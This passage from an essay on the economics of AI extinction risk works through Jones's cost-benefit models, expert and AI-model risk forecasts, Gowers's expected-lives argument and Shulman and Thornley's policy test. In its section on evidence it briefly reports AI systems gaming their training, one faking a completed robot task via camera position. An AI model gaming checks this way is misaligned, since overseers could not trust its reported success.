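per person. The yearly output of the United States, its GDP, is about $85,000 per person, so this is more than a year's output. But the payment protects decades of life, and people could spread it over the years before the danger arrives. Jones concludes that if the danger lies within the next two decades, spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much the spending achieves.

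The same multiplication gives very different answers for smaller risks.

| Risk of extinction removed | Worth to each American | Worth to 340 million Americans | Share of GDP per year, over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $34 trillion | 5.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $3.4 trillion | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $34 billion | 0.006% |
| 1 in a million | $10 | $3.4 billion | 0.0006% |

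At a risk of one in a million, the whole country should pay $3.4 billion once, or about $170 million a year for 20 years. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones says we want to act because life is so valuable and the risk is "there and not zero". But every risk in the table is above zero, and only the higher ones justify giving up a noticeable share of national income.

The first row is also the least reliable, because the $10 million comes from what people pay to avoid much smaller risks. Someone who has to pay $100,000 will miss the last dollar more than the first, so she would probably pay less than the risk multiplied by $10 million. For a 10 per cent risk, that calculation gives $1 million, which most people don't have.

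Jones compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP, mostly by cutting back on normal activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of the people it threatened. If AI is at least as dangerous, similar spending might make sense. Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown that 4 per cent was the right amount. People who stayed at home also lowered their own risk immediately, whereas a person who pays for AI safety research lowers everyone's risk by a tiny amount.

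### What the money would achieve

The $100,000 is the price of removing the whole risk, and nobody knows how to do that. Jones therefore builds a model in which people choose a share s of their income to spend on safety for a period of, say, ten years. At the end of it, AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The best share satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effect of spending × risk × value of life.

The effect of spending is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01. Using 0.01, with a risk of 1 per cent and a life worth 180 times a year's consumption, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, so s is about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

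A fuller version allows for diminishing returns and for a part of the risk that no money can remove:

risk = (1 − φ) × δ + φ × δ × e^(−ax),

where δ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money could remove, x is spending and a measures how well spending works. In the main case δ is 1 per cent, φ is a half, and spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Jones calculates that people should then spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Changing one assumption at a time gives results from 5.9 per cent, if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5 per cent, if people also care about a future population as large as today's. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with risks drawn from between 0 and 2 per cent and a wide range of other assumptions. The average was 8.1 per cent of GDP, but in a third of the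 simulations the best amount was zero.

The optimal spending is zero when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones notes that this happens in the main case if the starting risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent. We calculate from the formula that the cut-off is about 0.24 per cent. So under Jones's model, it is optimal to spend nothing on some risks that are far above zero.

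The larger figures seem too high even on Jones's assumptions. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values the life that remains after the decade at about 120 years' income, so the reduction is worth 0.0033 × 120, or 0.4 years' income. The model appears to include ten years of spending in the fall in risk but only one year in the cost. The choice of period mattered in the same way for Weitzman's value of life.

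Counting all ten years' costs reduces the 1.8 per cent to 0.18 per cent, which is still more than $50 billion a year. In the main case of the fuller model, the first dollar now buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero unless the starting risk is above about 2.4 per cent.

Safety spending may still be worthwhile, because this result depends on how much spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. The main case uses a pessimistic estimate. It implies that 1 per cent of a year's GDP, or about $310 billion, would lower a 1 per cent risk of extinction by only about one chance in 29,000. The first few billion dollars could easily be worth their cost if they went to cheap and effective measures.

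### Estimates that nobody can check

The probability is just as uncertain. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) adds that Hubinger considered the current risk low. According to *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026), Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes extinction.

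Panels of forecasters usually give lower figures. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked AI experts about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The table combines the median answers from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The latter also gives forecasts by four leading AI models.

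| Who made the forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Extinction is only one form such a catastrophe could take, so its probability can be no higher than these figures. Some people's estimates differ much more. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 per cent, and the worried group put it at 20 per cent. If the catastrophe killed everyone and each life is valued at $10 million, removing the risk would be worth $12,000 a person on the first estimate and $2 million on the second.

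*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists estimates by well-known people, from above 95 per cent for Yudkowsky to "above 0%" for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman's estimate is compatible with spending almost nothing to avoid the risk or spending a great deal. Shendruk objects to all such figures because they rest on no data. Rain forecasts use physics and long records, but AI has never caused an extinction, so there is no past rate to use. Averaging many experts' guesses doesn't help if none of them has any evidence.

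Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that nobody can score forecasts of extinction by AI. The usual way to test a forecaster is to set a deadline and wait, but if a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it. Harford also quotes Hinton, who called 10 per cent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to estimate the risk sensibly.

These objections are good reasons not to care whether someone says 8 per cent or 12, but they are equally good reasons to distrust a confident claim that the risk is one in a million. Suppose a woman thinks there is one chance in ten that Hubinger's 10 per cent is about right, and that otherwise there is no danger. Her overall probability is 1 per cent, the figure Jones starts from. To get below one in a million, she would have to be 99.999 per cent sure that Hubinger was wrong, and the history of collider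 safety shows how hard it is to justify that much confidence.

But she needs some reason to give him even one chance in ten. As Shendruk says, religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, and a prediction alone is hardly evidence. Evidence about AI has to come from how the systems behave. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley describe an AI that learned to exploit the position of a camera to make it look as if a robot hand had completed a task. Another learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level, and kept running to the right after researchers moved the coin. Such cases show that training can produce goals that nobody intended, but we can't infer from them how likely a much more capable system is to kill everyone.

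We would learn more from smaller disasters. The institute's experts gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. People can check such forecasts, and Harford suggests that we might learn something about larger risks from the losses.

### Eight million lives in expectation

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has joined the advisory panel of a new institute where mathematicians will work on AI safety. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, argues that if they can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, their work is surely worth doing, because it saves over eight million lives in expectation:

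0.001 × 8.2 billion people = 8.2 million.

The calculation is correct if 0.1 per cent means a tenth of a percentage point. If instead the mathematicians remove a thousandth of a 1 per cent risk, the probability falls by one in 100,000 and the expected number of lives saved is 82,000. The two readings are easy to confuse, and they differ by a factor of 100.

Gowers treats the reduction as hypothetical, and says that he is far too uncertain to recommend any particular view of the risk. Removing a tenth of a percentage point would be a remarkable achievement for one institute. If the whole risk is 1 per cent, at most ten projects can each remove that much, and a thousand projects can remove no more than a thousandth of a point each on average, which again gives 82,000 lives per project.

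That would still be an excellent result, and a much smaller one would be enough. A one in 100 million chance of preventing extinction saves 82 lives on average, which may be enough to justify a small institute. But with effects this small, it is hard to tell whether the work helps at all. A better theory of AI might also help companies build dangerous systems sooner, and if the chance of this causing extinction were one in 50 million, the work would on average cause more deaths than it prevented. So the calculation is sound when there is evidence for the size of the reduction in risk, after subtracting any harm, and when the same people and money couldn't do more good elsewhere. With a chance of one in 1,000, the argument is also far from fanaticism. The number of people alive is fixed, so nobody can make up for a smaller probability by claiming that more lives are at stake.

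### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley apply a similar test to government measures against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. The measures include developing better protective equipment, monitoring wastewater for new germs, taking missiles off high alert and funding AI safety research. Together, they expect these to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

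1. The world will have fewer than nine billion people, so in such a catastrophe each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying. A reduction of 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. With 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
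4. If the benefit comes only after ten years, and benefits lose 7 per cent of their value for each year of delay, it is worth $646 billion today.

The measures therefore pass an ordinary cost-benefit test on cautious assumptions, even without counting benefits to foreigners. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and those years alone are worth about $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley think the measures would more realistically reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

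The weak step is the estimate that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking us to imagine a great many worlds that match our evidence about this one, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the estimate easier to picture, but it isn't independent evidence. The measures break even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so the cautious version doesn't leave much room for error.

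Most of the money on the list would go on pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley argue that this spending pays for itself if it prevents enough outbreaks like Covid-19, whose cost and rough frequency we know. AI safety and governance would take at most $10 billion, which on the same assumptions is well spent if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by one chance in 65,000. Someone who distrusts every large estimate of AI risk could accept that, provided she thinks the research has some real effect.

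Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out future generations. Philosophers known as longtermists argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent vast numbers of good lives. Shulman and Thornley say this argument "overshoots" because, if the loss is great enough, it would require a government to impose extreme sacrifices on people today for minuscule reductions in risk. The government might have to build underground colonies whose residents never leave, or cut pensions and medical care to pay for safety, and voters would soon throw it out. Under cost-benefit analysis, spending stops at roughly what the reduction in risk is worth to the people paying for it.

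That is a good reason for a government to use cost-benefit analysis, but it doesn't address the longtermists' moral claim. Future people can't vote or pay, so a method based on what voters would pay may undervalue them. Shulman and Thornley reply that the difference matters little in practice, since policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk by almost as much as longtermist ones. If longtermists want more, such as refuges to help civilization recover, they can try to persuade people to pay for it.

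### What governments pay to stop asteroids

Governments already spend money to reduce one risk of extinction, asteroid strikes. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, estimates what the United States spends on this per life saved. In 2022 NASA changed a harmless asteroid's path by crashing a spacecraft into it. Chevalier estimates that, without any defence, the yearly chance of an asteroid destroying the United States or a large part of it is about 2.4 in a million, and guesses that the American programme has halved it. Over ten years, this reduces the risk by 12 in a million and saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation. The programme cost about $3 billion, or roughly $750,000 a life. Jones's model uses $7.5 million a life for the same ten-year horizon.

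Chevalier suggests several explanations. People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths, or they may find such small probabilities hard to judge. Countries can also leave asteroid defence to others, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Hardly any country outside the United States and Europe spends a meaningful amount on it. Free-riding could be worse with AI, because a country that holds back its AI development also loses income, and its rivals may go faster.

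Low spending on protection is weaker evidence that people place a low value on it than it looks. Someone who buys a smoke alarm for $20 might have been willing to pay much more, and NASA may likewise have paid less for asteroid protection than it was worth. Unless governments turned down further protection at a similar price, the comparison doesn't show that they undervalue the risk. Chevalier's assumption of constant returns implies that they did turn it down, but doesn't establish it. What governments spend also doesn't settle what they should spend. Chevalier accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest much more in reducing the risk from AI, and uses asteroids to show how far current practice is from that.

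### How much risk to accept for growth

People also have to decide whether to build the dangerous technology at all. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines that using advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Continuing is worthwhile as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth,

where the value of a year of life is in years of consumption. For an average American it is about 6, so the cost of continuing is 1 per cent × 6, or 6 per cent, which is less than 10. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them compared with extra consumption. They should stop when its value reaches 10.

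How soon that happens depends on how fast the benefit of extra consumption falls, which η measured in Weitzman's model. With logarithmic utility (η = 1), people should continue for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. With η = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and the total risk is 4 per cent. With η = 3, the total risk is 2 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the cost is 12 per cent from the start, and the average American should stop immediately for all three values of η.

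Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction when people adopt the technology. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When η is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption is worth only a little more than rapid growth. This makes people cautious about risking death for greater consumption. The same curve has no lower limit, which led to Weitzman's result, but Jones sets the utility of death at zero, so the worst outcome has a finite utility.

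The figures in the last column are much higher because both sides of the trade are chances of dying. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. On these figures, Hubinger's estimate of over 10 per cent would be too great a risk to accept for growth when η is 2 or 3, but it might be acceptable for a cure for most diseases.

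People facing the same extinction would disagree about such a gamble even if they agreed on its probability. When η is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 times her yearly consumption, compared with 6 times for the average American. A yearly risk of 2 per cent is therefore as bad for her as losing 5 per cent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent growth, so she should continue. The equivalent loss for the average American is 12 per cent, so he should stop.

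The models also leave out the option of waiting. Jones notes that it may be best to delay using AI while safety research lowers the risk, and to accept the remaining risk only when further research no longer helps. How long to wait depends on how quickly that research progresses.
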